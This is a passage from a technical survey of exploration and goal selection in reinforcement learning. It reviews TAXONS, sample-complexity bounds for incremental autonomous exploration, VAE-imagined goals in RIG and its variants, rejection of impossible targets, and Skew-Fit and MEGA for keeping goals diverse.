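| Ant | 41.6% | 55.9% | 0.74 |
| Kuka arm | 39.2% | 63.9% | 0.61 |

The gap is widest for the arm, perhaps partly because the camera views that table from the side, so movement towards or away from the camera changes the picture less.

Paolo and colleagues also compared their method with simpler ones, a comparison that the AGME experiments lack. Randomly generated and selected policies covered very little in any environment. Searching for diverse parameters instead of diverse outcomes was no better than giving each policy a random label. An autoencoder with untrained, random weights did well in the maze but only moderately on the other two tasks, so simple scenes may need little feature learning. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity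 algorithms* (2022) reports a later version of the experiments, with the same advantage over the simpler methods in a fourth environment, Billiard.

Coverage on this scale takes many trials. To reach 66% of the 2,500 cells, the maze archive must hold at least 1,650 policies. The archive gains five policies per round, so this takes at least 330 rounds and 33,000 runs. AGME stores every outcome and needed only 2,000 trials to move its disc to positions across the table, but its policies had far fewer parameters than the neural network that controls the maze robot.

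Learned features can in principle fix the problem with pixel distance, because a code that captures the cube's position keeps changing after the cube has moved by its own width. But the autoencoder's training doesn't require it to encode position. On the ant, the version of TAXONS that used only novelty did significantly worse than the full algorithm. Paolo and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder at first learned to reconstruct the large body and ignored the legs, so novel codes meant novel positions. They think it later began to reconstruct the legs, and the search then collected new leg arrangements instead of new positions. The version that used only surprise beat the full algorithm on the ant, since the body affects the reconstruction error more than the legs do, but it did worse in the maze and with the arm.

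Paolo and colleagues treat the legs as a distractor and call sensitivity to distractors a major limitation. However, the ant controls its legs, so an image of them in a new arrangement is as achievable as an image of the ant somewhere else. The coverage score counts only position, so part of the apparent failure comes from how coverage is measured. A flickering screen in the background would be a clearer problem, because the autoencoder could not learn to predict the screen's pixels and surprise would remain high whatever the ant did.

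The scores also measure only where the archived policies went. Paolo and colleagues suggest that a user could later encode a goal image and run the policy with the nearest code, but they did not test this.

### Incremental exploration in theory

Neither AGME nor TAXONS can tell when it has found everything, and neither is guaranteed to find everything. A separate line of theory provides both a way to tell and a guarantee, for a much simpler kind of world. In *Autonomous Exploration For Navigating In MDPs*, Lim and Auer (2012) consider an agent in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities p(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent gets no rewards. It has to learn to navigate, and it is scored by how much exploration it uses.

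The agent starts in a state s₀ and can return there at any time with a RESET action. It also receives a radius L. A state is L-controllable if some policy reaches it from s₀ within L steps on average. In *Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs*, Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020) prefer "controllable" to "reachable" because an agent can reach some states only by luck.

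Lim and Auer showed that finding all L-controllable states can take a number of steps that grows exponentially with L. For example, suppose a building has one-way corridors, and each of the agent's first 20 steps takes it left or right at random, so it ends up in one of about a million rooms. Every room has a set of buttons, one of which opens a door to the same hall. The right button varies from room to room, so the agent has to learn it separately in each one.

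An agent that knows all the buttons gets to the hall in exactly 21 steps, so the hall is controllable for L = 21. Most places on the way are not, because the agent has to reset each time a random turn takes it the wrong way. Reaching one particular spot j random turns away takes 3(2ʲ − 1) steps on average, which is 21 steps for three turns and 45 for four. Only 16 states are therefore controllable within 21 steps: the start, the 14 spots up to three turns away, and the hall. But to reach the hall reliably, the agent must learn the buttons in most of a million rooms.

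Lim and Auer therefore ask only for the incrementally controllable states, which the agent can reach without relying on states outside the set. Chen, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2023), in *Layered State Discovery for Incremental Autonomous Exploration*, show how to construct this set in layers. For any set of states X, let V*_X(s₀ → s) be the smallest average number of steps to s among policies that reset whenever they leave X. Then define

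$$\mathcal{T}_L(X) = \{\,s : V^{\star}_X(s_0 \to s) \le L\,\}$$

Starting from X = {s₀}, one applies this operation repeatedly until X stops growing. The result is the set of incrementally L-controllable states. In the building, this set contains the start and the 14 nearby spots, but not the hall.

The restriction leaves out some outcomes that an agent can control. For example, a robot that tips out a box of balls cannot choose how they scatter, but it may be able to gather them in one corner from any arrangement. If tipping out the box is the only way to begin, the incremental definition excludes the outcome where the balls are in the corner.

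### How the guarantees work

The algorithm by Tarbouriech and colleagues, DisCo (for Discover and Control), searches outward much as AGME does, but it adds a state only when it can reach that state reliably. It keeps a set K of states it controls and a set U of states it has seen but does not yet control. At the start, K holds only s₀. Each round has four parts:

1. The agent goes to every state in K and tries every action there until it has enough samples to estimate the transition probabilities. Any new states it encounters go into U.
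2. It sets aside every state in U that no action from K reaches with an estimated probability of at least about 1/L. If the chance is lower than that at every step, the average wait exceeds L steps.
3. For each remaining candidate, it computes a route through K, using the most favourable transition probabilities that are consistent with its data.
4. It moves the candidate with the shortest route into K if that route takes at most L steps.

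The agent stops searching when no candidate remains or the shortest route is too long. Because the estimates are optimistic, a state that looks too far away is, with high probability, really too far away. The agent finally recomputes all its routes, since states added late may provide shorter routes to earlier ones.

Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, DisCo needs at most

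$$\frac{L^3 N A}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{L^2\,\Gamma}{\varepsilon} + N\right)$$

steps. A is the number of actions, and N is the number of states that are incrementally controllable within L + ε steps. Γ is the largest number of those states to which a single action can lead, and ε is the number of steps by which a route may exceed the shortest one. They give the bound for Lim and Auer's algorithm, UcbExplore, as L⁶NA/ε³. UcbExplore also promises less, because its route to a state may take up to L + ε steps even if the state is right next to the start. In a simulated chain of states with L = 4.5, DisCo found the controllable states sooner at all three settings of ε, and its lead grew as ε shrank.

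Later work expresses the error as a fraction of L. *Autonomous Exploration for Navigating in MDPs Using Blackbox RL Algorithms*, by Gajane, Auer and Ortner, converts the two older bounds to this scale, keeping only the leading term of DisCo's bound, L⁵ΓNA/ε². The table shows them alongside the bounds that Chen and colleagues list for newer algorithms. S is now the number of states that are incrementally controllable within (1 + ε)L steps.

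| Algorithm | Steps needed, apart from constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| UcbExplore (2012) | L³SA/ε³ |
| DisCo (2020) | L³SΓA/ε² |
| VALAE (2022) | LS₂ₗA/ε², where S₂ₗ counts the states within 2L steps |
| LAE (2023) | LSΓA/ε² |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | LSₗA/ε², where Sₗ counts the states within L steps |

Halving the permitted error multiplies the first bound by eight and the others by four, if the sets of states stay the same. Chen and colleagues list UcbExplore with an extra factor Γ, which Gajane and colleagues and Tarbouriech and colleagues leave out. The lower bound and VALAE come from *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path* (2022). VALAE comes close to the lower bound in many worlds, but Chen and colleagues show that S₂ₗ can be exponentially larger than S. Gajane and colleagues' more general method converts any reinforcement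 learning algorithm with sufficiently small regret (the reward it loses while learning) into an exploration algorithm. This generality requires extra steps, with bounds that grow as S³ or S⁴.

In all these formulas, the work required grows with the number of states that the agent can learn to control. Adding a billion unreachable states would not increase it, because the agent never sees them and does not have to rule them out. Those states would add work for an agent that draws its goals from the observation space.

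The total number of states still appears in DisCo's bound, inside a logarithm that the formula above omits. There are so many possible images that even the logarithm of their number is large. For the 50 by 50 camera, that logarithm is 7,500 × ln 256, or about 41,600, and DisCo's leading term contains its square, about 1.7 billion. Chen and colleagues removed this dependence with a variant of their algorithm LAE, in which the logarithm involves only the incrementally controllable states and the agent need not know their number beforehand. LAE also works when the number of states is infinite. Lim and Auer had claimed the same for UcbExplore, but Tarbouriech and colleagues found a gap in that part of the proof, which Lim and Auer acknowledged.

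### Why the theory does not carry over to pixels

All these algorithms treat each state as a separate entry in a table and count how often each action led from one state to another. They fail if every distinct image is a state and the camera is slightly noisy, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice and its counts almost never rise above one. No policy can produce one exact pattern of noise within L steps on average, so by the formal definition the agent controls almost nothing, even if it can move its arm well.

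A noiseless camera would remove that difficulty, but the agent would still have to learn every state separately. Suppose the three-jointed arm, with its million postures (100 settings per joint), moves one joint by one setting at a time. It then has six actions, and the furthest postures are 150 steps from the middle. With ε = 0.1, the expression in the lower bound comes to 9 × 10¹⁰ steps. The bound describes the worst possible world of that size, and a predictable arm is much easier to learn. But an agent that uses a table can't take advantage of neighbouring postures behaving alike. AGME relies on that similarity, though it gives up the guarantee.

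A single picture may also not be enough to predict what happens next, because it does not show how fast a ball is rolling or what is behind a box. Two situations that look the same then share one entry in the table, and that entry's transition probabilities depend on how the agent got there.

Tarbouriech and colleagues left continuous states, and networks that generalise between states, to future work. *DISCOVER* (2025) offers a guarantee for choosing goals on the way to a distant target without treating every goal separately. Its set of achievable goals begins with the initial state and grows to include goals close enough to ones the agent has already selected. The proof assumes that the value of each goal, which reflects how easily the agent can reach it, is a linear function of known features. A designer can often write down such features for a hand position, but the agent would have to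 learn them first for camera images.

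## Can a learned model of images supply achievable goals?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) offers another way to sample goals, because it can generate new images as well as compress existing ones. The agent trains the VAE on images of scenes that can occur, then samples goals from its latent space. Most of these goals decode to plausible scenes, such as a ball somewhere on a table, but the agent may not be able to put the ball there.

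### Watching first, then acting

The agent that Péré and colleagues built learns in two stages. In the first, it takes no actions and only receives 10,000 images of an object in different places. A learning algorithm compresses each image to a short code, and a density estimate fitted to these codes gives a distribution for drawing new ones. Drawing a new code amounts to picking an existing one at random and adding Gaussian noise.

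In the second stage, the agent acts, first making 100 random movements to start its archive and then running 5,000 more trials. In some of these trials it moves at random again, and in the rest it draws a code as its goal and tries a variation of the stored movement whose outcome has the code nearest to that goal.

The simulated arm has seven joints, and 21 parameters set each movement. If its tip touches the object, the object sticks to it until the movement ends. In one task the object is a ball, and in the other it is an arrow that can also turn. The 70-by-70-pixel images show the object but not the arm.

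Péré and colleagues compared five ways of compressing the images:

- an ordinary autoencoder
- a VAE
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the straight directions along which the images vary most
- Isomap, which preserves distances measured along chains of similar images
- a VAE with "radial flow", which can reshape the usual bell curve to suit quantities such as angles

They also ran one agent whose goals were the object's true coordinates and another that only moved at random. Each method had five runs.

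All the learned goal spaces except the radial-flow VAE's matched or beat the true coordinates and did far better than random movement. In the example runs with the ball, the agent with the VAE found about 2,400 movements that displaced it, while the agent with the true coordinates found about 1,600. With the radial-flow VAE, the agent rarely moved the ball and covered only a small part of the table. Because there were only five runs, the evidence that learned spaces can match hand-made ones is stronger than the evidence that they can beat them.

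The algorithms often did better with ten latent dimensions than with the true number, which is two for the ball and three for the arrow. On the ball task, the VAE and PCA did worse with two dimensions than with ten, the autoencoder did equally well, and Isomap did slightly better. On the arrow task, every ten-dimensional learned space except the radial-flow VAE's beat the true coordinates, but with three dimensions only the VAE's clearly did.

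Péré and colleagues attribute this to unreachable goals. In the training images, the ball could be anywhere in a square, but the arm could move it only within the largest disc that fits inside that square. About 21% of the images therefore showed the ball out of reach, and using them as goals pushes exploration towards the edge of the disc. In higher dimensions, a larger share of a cube lies outside the largest sphere that fits inside it, so the agent should draw unreachable goals more often.

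However, the pictures of the ball still vary in only two ways, so their codes do not fill a ten-dimensional cube. The noise in the density estimate may matter more. The estimate scales this noise by a factor of n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of images and d the number of dimensions. For 10,000 images, the factor rises from 0.22 in two dimensions to 0.52 in ten, so goals are further from the codes of real pictures.

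### Where the training images come from

Cartoni and Baldassarre object that these images came from an unspecified outside process that had to sample all the possible outcomes. Someone still had to know what belonged in the goal space, even though no one had to design it.

In the experiments, this process was a program that placed the object at random and drew a picture. About 79% of its pictures of the ball showed something the arm could achieve, while almost no images of random pixels do. The program had therefore ruled out nearly all unachievable images before the agent first moved.

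Péré and colleagues had already defended the watching stage in their introduction by pointing to infants, who can hardly control their movements in their first weeks but spend much of their time watching other people move things. What infants learn by watching helps them later when they learn to act.

This is a good argument for learning features from observation, but a weaker one for drawing goals from those observations. An infant also sees passing cars and adults cooking, and it doesn't see a ball in every possible position equally often. The training images in these experiments, by contrast, contained almost nothing irrelevant.

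Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer (2021), in *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces*, accept that it is hardly possible to collect representative images when nobody knows the possible outcomes. They therefore tested a real robot that collected its own images. A six-jointed arm stood in an arena with a tennis ball, and a camera took 64-by-64-pixel images. The robot made 2,000 random movements, trained a VAE on images from this phase, and then drew goals from the VAE for the rest of its 5,000 trials.

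The researchers divided the ball's possible positions into 900 cells and counted how many the ball reached. After the robot switched to latent goals, the ball reached new cells clearly faster. With a VAE trained instead on a ready-made set of images, the robot did at least as well as with hand-made coordinates. The program that tracked the ball for those coordinates sometimes failed when the arm hid the ball.

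The advantage over random movement was smaller than in earlier simulations. Laversanne-Finot and colleagues suspect this was because the ball was too easy to move. That probably also helped the VAE, because random movements had already sent the ball to many places. If those movements had never touched the ball, all 2,000 training pictures would have shown it in the same place, and so would the VAE's goals.

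### Reinforcement learning with imagined goals

Nair and colleagues used the same idea to train a goal-conditioned policy. Their algorithm, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), also learns from images that the agent collects itself:

1. The robot acts at random while its camera records images. In simulation, 100 images were enough for reaching, and the other tasks used 10,000.
2. A VAE trains on these images.
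3. The codes of the images don't exactly follow the VAE's standard bell curve, so the algorithm fits a new curve to them, with its own mean and spread in every dimension.
4. For each attempt, the agent draws a latent goal from the fitted curve. The policy works on codes instead of raw images.
5. When the agent trains on a step from its replay buffer, it replaces the goal half the time with a new one from the fitted curve. It then recalculates the reward, which is the negative latent distance to the goal.
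6. After each attempt, the agent also applies ordinary hindsight relabelling, with later images from the same attempt as goals.
7. The VAE periodically trains further on a mixture of the original images and newer ones.

The agent uses an imagined goal as a code and never has to turn it into a picture. When a user later supplies a real goal image, the encoder converts it to the same kind of code.

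Relabelling with imagined goals is useful when the reward is latent distance, because every step then gives the agent some information about every goal. If the agent earned a reward only on success, imagined goals would be almost useless for relabelling, because a random goal almost never matches what the agent did. On a simulated pushing task, the agent learned much better from an equal mixture of imagined goals and later images than from either alone.

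On a real robot arm, RIG took about 10,000 samples, or about an hour of practice, to learn to reach. Learning to push a puck took about 25,000 samples, which would take two and a half hours at the same rate. In 15 test trials, the puck ended up 4.5 ± 2.5 cm from its goal (mean and standard deviation). With hindsight relabelling on raw images, the puck ended up 14.9 ± 5.4 cm away.

That comparison is weak evidence about whether imagined goals are good, because the other method also lacked the learned codes and used pixel distance. In the simulated comparisons, Nair and colleagues let the competing methods practise on real goal images from the same distribution as the test goals. These methods still did worse, which suggests that RIG's advantage came largely from its codes and reward.

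RIG does not need a VAE trained in advance. In another set of simulations, the VAE started untrained and was trained every 3,000 steps on the images the policy had collected. The agent still learned good policies, although the pushing task was slightly easier than in the main experiments. This largely answers Cartoni and Baldassarre's objection, since RIG doesn't require outside knowledge of the outcomes.

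### Plausible images and achievable goals

Collecting its own images does not guarantee that the agent will draw achievable goals. RIG's goals can fail to help in three ways.

**Goals stay near the training images.** If random actions move the puck only a few centimetres, most goals drawn from the fitted curve are short pushes, so the agent mostly practises those. Retraining adds new scenes only if the policy produces them, and common scenes still outnumber rare ones. Skew-Fit, a later extension of RIG, gives rare images more weight. Distances can also become unreliable for scenes outside the training data, because the encoder may give them arbitrary codes.

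**A latent point can decode to an impossible scene.** In the arena used by Laversanne-Finot and colleagues, the tennis ball moved roughly in a circle. If a VAE arranges the codes of such pictures in a ring, a bell curve fitted to them peaks at the centre, where there are no training images. The decoder might turn that central point into a ball in the middle of the arena, a blur or two faint balls. The agent also gets no useful direction from this goal, because every position on the ring is equally far from it. Péré and colleagues warn that a bell curve is a poor fit for periodic quantities such as angles. *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* gives other examples of impossible scenes, such as objects that float or pass through solid surfaces.

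**A learned model can generate realistic goal images that the robot can't reach from its current starting state.** If the robot has practised with a red puck and a blue one, its VAE can generate images of either. When only the blue puck is on the table, the robot can't reach any goal that shows the red one, even if it has reached that goal before.

A goal with the wrong colour can greatly weaken the learning signal, though it doesn't remove it completely. Suppose the code stores colour and position in separate dimensions, and the two colours are 3 units apart. If the puck is 1 unit from its goal position, the latent distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.16. Moving the puck to its goal position reduces this to 3, so the reward improves by only 0.16, compared with 1 if the goal had the right colour.

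Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, measured how often a generator makes the last two kinds of mistake. Their agent moves through a small grid with lava, looking for a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. About 3% of the generated targets showed situations that can never occur, such as a grid without the agent in it. About 5% showed possible situations that the agent could no longer reach. For instance, the agent cannot drop the sword, so once it has picked the sword up, it can't return to a state without it. These rates come from simple grids and could be quite different for camera images.

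Newer agents have similar problems. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Director, a 2022 agent, among those that may choose unreachable goals. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a robot model to reduce the mismatch between the images it imagines and those a separate model predicts from its actions.

### Using the first image as context

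*Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem of the missing red puck. Its algorithm, context-conditioned RIG (CC-RIG), uses the first image of each attempt, x₀, to determine which objects and background the goals should contain.

One encoder turns x₀ into a context code c. Another produces a code z for a later image x from the same attempt. The decoder rebuilds x from both codes. Training maximises

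$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,x_0)}\big[\log p(x|z,c)\big] - \beta D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,x_0)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \log p(x_0|c)$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary VAE, except that both networks also receive the first image. The last term trains the network to reconstruct x₀ from c alone. The KL penalty discourages storing information in z but not in c, so training favours using c for whatever stays the same during an attempt, such as the puck's colour, and z for what changes, such as the puck's position.

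To set a goal, the agent draws a new z and keeps c. The decoded picture then shows the puck that is on the table, but in a different place. The agent also keeps c when it relabels old steps, so it never trains on a blue-puck attempt with a red-puck goal.

In simulation, the puck had a random colour in every attempt. RIG never improved on its initial random policy, whereas CC-RIG came close to an agent that knew the true positions. In another task, a point had to move around walls in one of 15 arrangements. RIG levelled off at a poor result, and CC-RIG again approached the agent with full information, though it needed more practice.

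These results don't show how much of RIG's failure came from impossible goals, because CC-RIG also changes the codes the policy receives and the distances that determine its reward. A test that kept RIG's codes but removed goals with the wrong colour would have separated these effects.

Nair and colleagues also tested CC-RIG on a real robot that pushed one object at a time around a bin. The robot trained mainly on 50,000 samples of random interaction with 20 objects, collected in about three hours, and then practised a little more with its own policy. The table gives the distance between the object's final position and its goal, measured in the camera images and on the physical objects.

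| Method | Distance in the image, in pixels (mean of 40 trials) | Physical distance, in cm (median of 10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | 93.9 ± 41.7 | 17.1 ± 8.2 |
| CC-RIG | 56.8 ± 34.5 | 14.0 ± 6.9 |
| CC-RIG, new objects | 53.1 ± 24.9 | 11.5 ± 2.9 |

The improvement in the images is large compared with the uncertainty from 40 trials. The physical improvement of 3.1 cm could easily be chance, since each method had ten trials and the results varied widely. Even with CC-RIG, the objects typically ended up more than 10 cm from their goals, so the robot was far less precise than the one RIG trained with a single puck. But it handled new objects at least as well as familiar ones.

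The context code separates what changes during an attempt from what stays the same, but some of what changes can be outside the robot's control. If a dog often walks through the picture, its position belongs in z, so the agent will sample goals that show the dog somewhere else. The first image can also become outdated. In Zhao and colleagues' grid, it might show the agent without the sword, even though the agent has since picked it up and can't undo that.

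### Adding physical constraints

*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* introduces physics-informed RIG (PI-RIG), a variant of RIG designed to prevent impossible scenes. Its VAE has one set of latent variables for the state and motion of objects and another for their appearance. The decoder combines a trainable network with fixed calculations that represent known physics, and training penalises codes that violate physical constraints. The VAE can also train on labels for some of the physical variables, if they are available.

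To choose a goal, the agent draws several candidates from the VAE's prior. It gives each candidate z a score P(z) for physical validity and a score R(z|s) for how reachable it seems from the current state s. It then selects a candidate with probability proportional to P(z) × R(z|s). A floating puck should get a low P, and a puck in a valid but unreachable place should get a low R.

The physical constraints depend on the task. Pushing an object requires a model of contact, friction, momentum and the table's edges, and picking it up also requires a model of gravity and grasping. PI-RIG therefore loses part of the advantage of using images, because a designer again has to know what matters in the scene.

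The table shows the final distance to the target in three simulated tasks, measured from the hand in reaching and from the object in the other two.

| Method | Pushing | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI-RIG | 0.129 | 0.120 | 0.163 |
| RIG | 0.144 | 0.218 | 0.188 |
| CC-RIG | 0.188 | 0.267 | 0.379 |
| Skew-Fit | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.258 |
| Agent with the true state | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

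PI-RIG beat RIG on all three tasks, but Skew-Fit did better at pushing. The size of PI-RIG's improvement over RIG is unclear. For pushing, PI-RIG's distance is 10% shorter than RIG's by these figures, but *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* reports a 64% reduction based on its learning curves. For picking and placing, the corresponding reductions are 13% and 46%.

*Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* also claims that PI-RIG had the lowest latent distance to the goal on every task, but the paper's own results show a lower distance for Skew-Fit on all three. Latent distances are a poor basis for comparison anyway, because each method learns its own latent space, which can have a different scale. More seriously, none of the competing methods combined the new VAE with ordinary goal sampling, so the results do not show whether the physical constraints or the selection of candidates helped.

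### Rejecting impossible goals

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator as it is and train a separate network, the evaluator, to recognise impossible targets. For a state s and a target g, the evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of steps that the current policy will need. After a step from s to s′, training moves the estimate towards

D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g)

D is zero when the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without reaching it. If the target is impossible, every update adds a step and none lowers the estimate, so it keeps growing. The evaluator represents the estimate as probabilities over a limited range of step counts, so the agent can reject targets it is unlikely to reach within that range.

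Ordinary hindsight relabelling is not enough to train such an evaluator, because it uses only targets the agent has reached. With no impossible targets in its training data, the evaluator could wrongly rate one as easy. Zhao and colleagues therefore take half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator. Targets from other episodes help the evaluator recognise real situations that the agent can't reach from where it is now. Targets from the generator also include situations that can never occur.

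Skipper, an agent that plans routes through generated targets, trained on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares and then faced new grids with different amounts of lava. With the evaluator, it made significantly fewer plans that included impossible targets, and it did better on the new grids. The evaluator also helped LEAP, an agent that plans a chain of subgoals, where one impossible subgoal can ruin the whole plan.

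The evaluator's estimate depends on the current policy, so a goal that the agent has not yet learned to reach may seem permanently out of reach. Rejecting such goals could keep the agent from practising what it needs to learn. The evaluator also can't add achievable goals that the generator never proposes.

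## How can an agent's goals be kept from collapsing onto what it already does?

An agent that generates its goals with an image model trained on its own pictures can get stuck practising what it already does. Suppose a robot arm in front of a cabinet door moves at random and rarely catches the handle. Nearly all its pictures show the door closed, so its image model, a VAE, mostly generates closed doors as goals, and practising those goals produces more pictures of a closed door.

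Pong and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained the VAE of RIG, the agent with imagined goals, only on images the agent collected as it learned. In simulation, the door was closed in every goal, the puck was often in its starting position, and the object the arm should have learned to lift stayed in one place. These goals were all achievable, so a filter for impossible goals would not have helped.

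### Diverse goals and reliable control

Skew-Fit, their remedy, starts from a formal objective. It uses entropy, H, which measures how spread out a random quantity is. Entropy is zero if the quantity always has the same value and log n if it has n equally likely values. Let G be the goal of an attempt and S the image at the end of it (not the observation space, as in earlier formulas). The agent should maximise the mutual information between the two:

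$$I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G|S) = H(S) - H(S|G)$$

H(G|S) is the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing only the final image. Diverse goals raise the goal entropy H(G), and reliable control lowers H(G|S).

For example, an agent that picks four door angles equally often and always reaches them scores log 4. If the door stays closed whichever angle the agent picks, the goal can't be inferred from the final image, so H(G|S) is also log 4 and the score is zero. An agent that always chooses the closed door and always succeeds also scores zero, because H(G) is zero. The RIG agent at the cabinet is close to this case.

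The second form of the objective shows that the agent must be able to return to states on request, as well as visit many different ones. Ordinary goal-conditioned training already reduces H(G|S), because when a policy always reaches its goal, the state it reaches identifies the goal. The remaining task is to increase H(G), which is highest when goals are spread evenly over all valid images, but the agent doesn't know which images are valid.

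### Giving rare images more weight

Skew-Fit approximates an even spread by reweighting the images the agent has seen. Let p(s) be the density with which the agent's attempts produce image s, U the uniform distribution over valid images, and q the image model that supplies the goals. Fitting q to U means maximising the average of log q(s) over U. The agent has samples only from p, but it can correct for this:

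$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim U}[\log q(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[\frac{U(s)}{p(s)}\log q(s)\right] \propto \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{p(s)}\log q(s)\right]$$

U(s) drops out because it is the same for every valid image. Computing p(s) would require an accurate model of both the policy and the environment, so Skew-Fit substitutes the image model from the previous round, q_t. It also makes the strength of the correction adjustable with an exponent α below zero. From N visited images, it resamples image s_n with probability

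$$p_{\text{skewed}}(s_n) = \frac{q_t(s_n)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} q_t(s_m)^{\alpha}}$$

The next image model trains on the resampled images in the ordinary way. Because the N images already come from p, the resampled distribution for large N is proportional to p(s) × q_t(s)^α. If the model q_t exactly matches the distribution of visits p, the resampled distribution is proportional to p(s)^(1+α).

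The table shows the effect on the cabinet door. The second round assumes that the agent's attempts reproduce the goals of the first.

| | Door closed | Half open | Fully open | Drawer open (never seen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Share of goals, α = −0.5 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The same after a second round | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Share of goals, α = −1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

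With α = −1, one round makes the shares equal, but any error in the density estimate has its full effect. An exponent closer to 0 takes more rounds but reduces the effect of such errors. No exponent helps with the drawer, because reweighting cannot add an image the agent has never seen.

Pong and colleagues resample images instead of multiplying each image's training loss by its weight, because a few very large weights made training extremely erratic when they multiplied the losses. To test resampling, they trained VAEs on door images that a random policy had collected, most of which showed the door closed, and measured how well each VAE modelled an even mixture of door angles. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 20,178.0 with ordinary training, 20,175.9 with Skew-Fit's resampling, and 20,175.4 for a VAE trained directly on an even mixture, so Skew-Fit closed about four fifths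 of the gap.

In the full agent, RIG's VAE also provides the density estimates. These are unreliable early on, so the VAE trains without reweighting for the first 5,000 steps. In three of the four image tasks, the agent draws its goals from the resampled stored images instead of generating new ones, so the goals cannot include unreal scenes generated by the decoder, such as a floating puck.

### What the convergence proof assumes

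Pong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution of goals becomes uniform over all valid states, even though the agent doesn't know these states beforehand. They show that if every round raises the entropy of the distribution unless it is already uniform, and small changes in one round cause only small changes in the next, the entropy must approach its maximum.

If the image model matches the visits exactly, every α from −1 up to (but not including) 0 raises the entropy. For an imperfect model, they calculate how the entropy of the resampled distribution changes as α moves away from zero:

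$$\frac{dH}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{p}\big[\log p(s),\,\log q_t(s)\big]$$

If the covariance is positive, a slightly negative α raises the entropy. The model therefore only has to give generally higher densities to images the agent sees more often.

The result gives no lower limit for α, and the safe range could change from round to round. In practice, −1 usually worked well. For a simulated ant in a maze, Pong and colleagues used −2.5, which is outside the range covered by the simpler proof. With exact densities, −2.5 would overcorrect. In the door example, 71% of goals would show the door fully open and only 4% would show it closed.

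The proof also assumes unlimited samples and two things about the agent's behaviour. One is that every valid state has some chance of occurring in every round. Random actions can guarantee this if the agent can reach any state from any other, but the chance may be tiny. If random movements open the drawer once in ten million steps, the assumption holds, yet the robot may never see the drawer open.

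The other assumption is that the final states are at least as diverse as the goals. Without it, a policy could stay in one place no matter how varied its goals were. An untrained policy comes close to doing this, so the assumption is least plausible at the start of learning, when the agent most needs new experience.

### From four rooms to a real door

The first test did not require the agent to learn a policy. A point in a square of 11 by 11 units, divided into four rooms, moved to whatever goal it chose, with random errors of about 0.06 units. Its goals stayed mostly near the starting corner without reweighting, but spread almost evenly over all four rooms with α = −1. The errors were far too small to carry the point into another room by chance, so it reached the other rooms by repeatedly choosing goals at the edge of the area it had visited.

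In the ant maze, the agent also had to learn to walk, and its goals were positions on the floor. Pong and colleagues compared Skew-Fit with five other methods, including hindsight relabelling, a version of Goal GAN and the goal-selection rule from DISCERN, an agent that chooses goals from a varied store of past images. Only Skew-Fit made significant progress over six runs. The other goal-setting methods mostly chose goals near the start.

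In the simulated tasks, an arm had to open a door, push a puck or lift an object, using images of 48 by 48 pixels. The test goals were spread evenly over the valid states. Skew-Fit beat RIG and the other methods on all three tasks, and on pushing, its final distance to the goal was half that of the same agent without reweighting. In the lifting task, most methods picked up the object at a nearly constant rate throughout training. Skew-Fit's rate rose clearly because, after a few lucky lifts, the agent began to choose goals with the object in the air.

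Pong and colleagues trained a real robot to open a door without anyone resetting the door or the arm between attempts. Every seven and a half minutes, they tested the robot on five goal images and judged by eye whether the door ended at the right angle. With Skew-Fit, the robot occasionally opened the door after three hours and succeeded almost every time after five and a half. With plain RIG, it only began to open the door after five hours. They trained one agent with each method, and an early accidental opening could shift the learning curve considerably, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

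Results from another group are mixed: in the PI-RIG tests, Skew-Fit beat plain RIG at pushing and reaching but not at picking and placing.

### Always choosing the rarest outcome

Pursuing evenly spread goals does not quickly even out the outcomes in an agent's past experience. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of those outcomes matters more than the spread of goals. An off-policy agent trains on its whole replay buffer and can relabel any step with any goal, so the buffer needs varied outcomes, whichever goals the agent was pursuing. Their method, MEGA (Maximum Entropy Goal Achievement), always pursues the rarest outcome among the candidates it considers.

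Suppose the cabinet robot has made 100 attempts, of which 70 ended with the door closed, 20 with it half open and 10 with it fully open. If the robot reaches every goal it sets, MEGA needs 110 more attempts to bring all three outcomes to 70 each. If the goals for those 110 attempts were instead spread evenly across the three outcomes, the door would end up closed in 51% of all attempts, half open in 27% and fully open in 22%.

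The rule follows from asking which goal would most increase the entropy of the buffer. When the buffer is large, adding an outcome g′ increases its entropy more when −log p(g′) is larger, where p is the density of past outcomes. The best goal is therefore the one whose pursuit gives the highest −log p(g′) on average. To find it, the agent would have to predict what happens when it pursues each goal, which is hardest for the goals it has tried least. If it instead assumes that it will reach each goal exactly, the best goal is the one with the lowest density. Pitis and colleagues also tried a learned prediction in a maze, which slightly reduced the number of steps but tripled the computing time.

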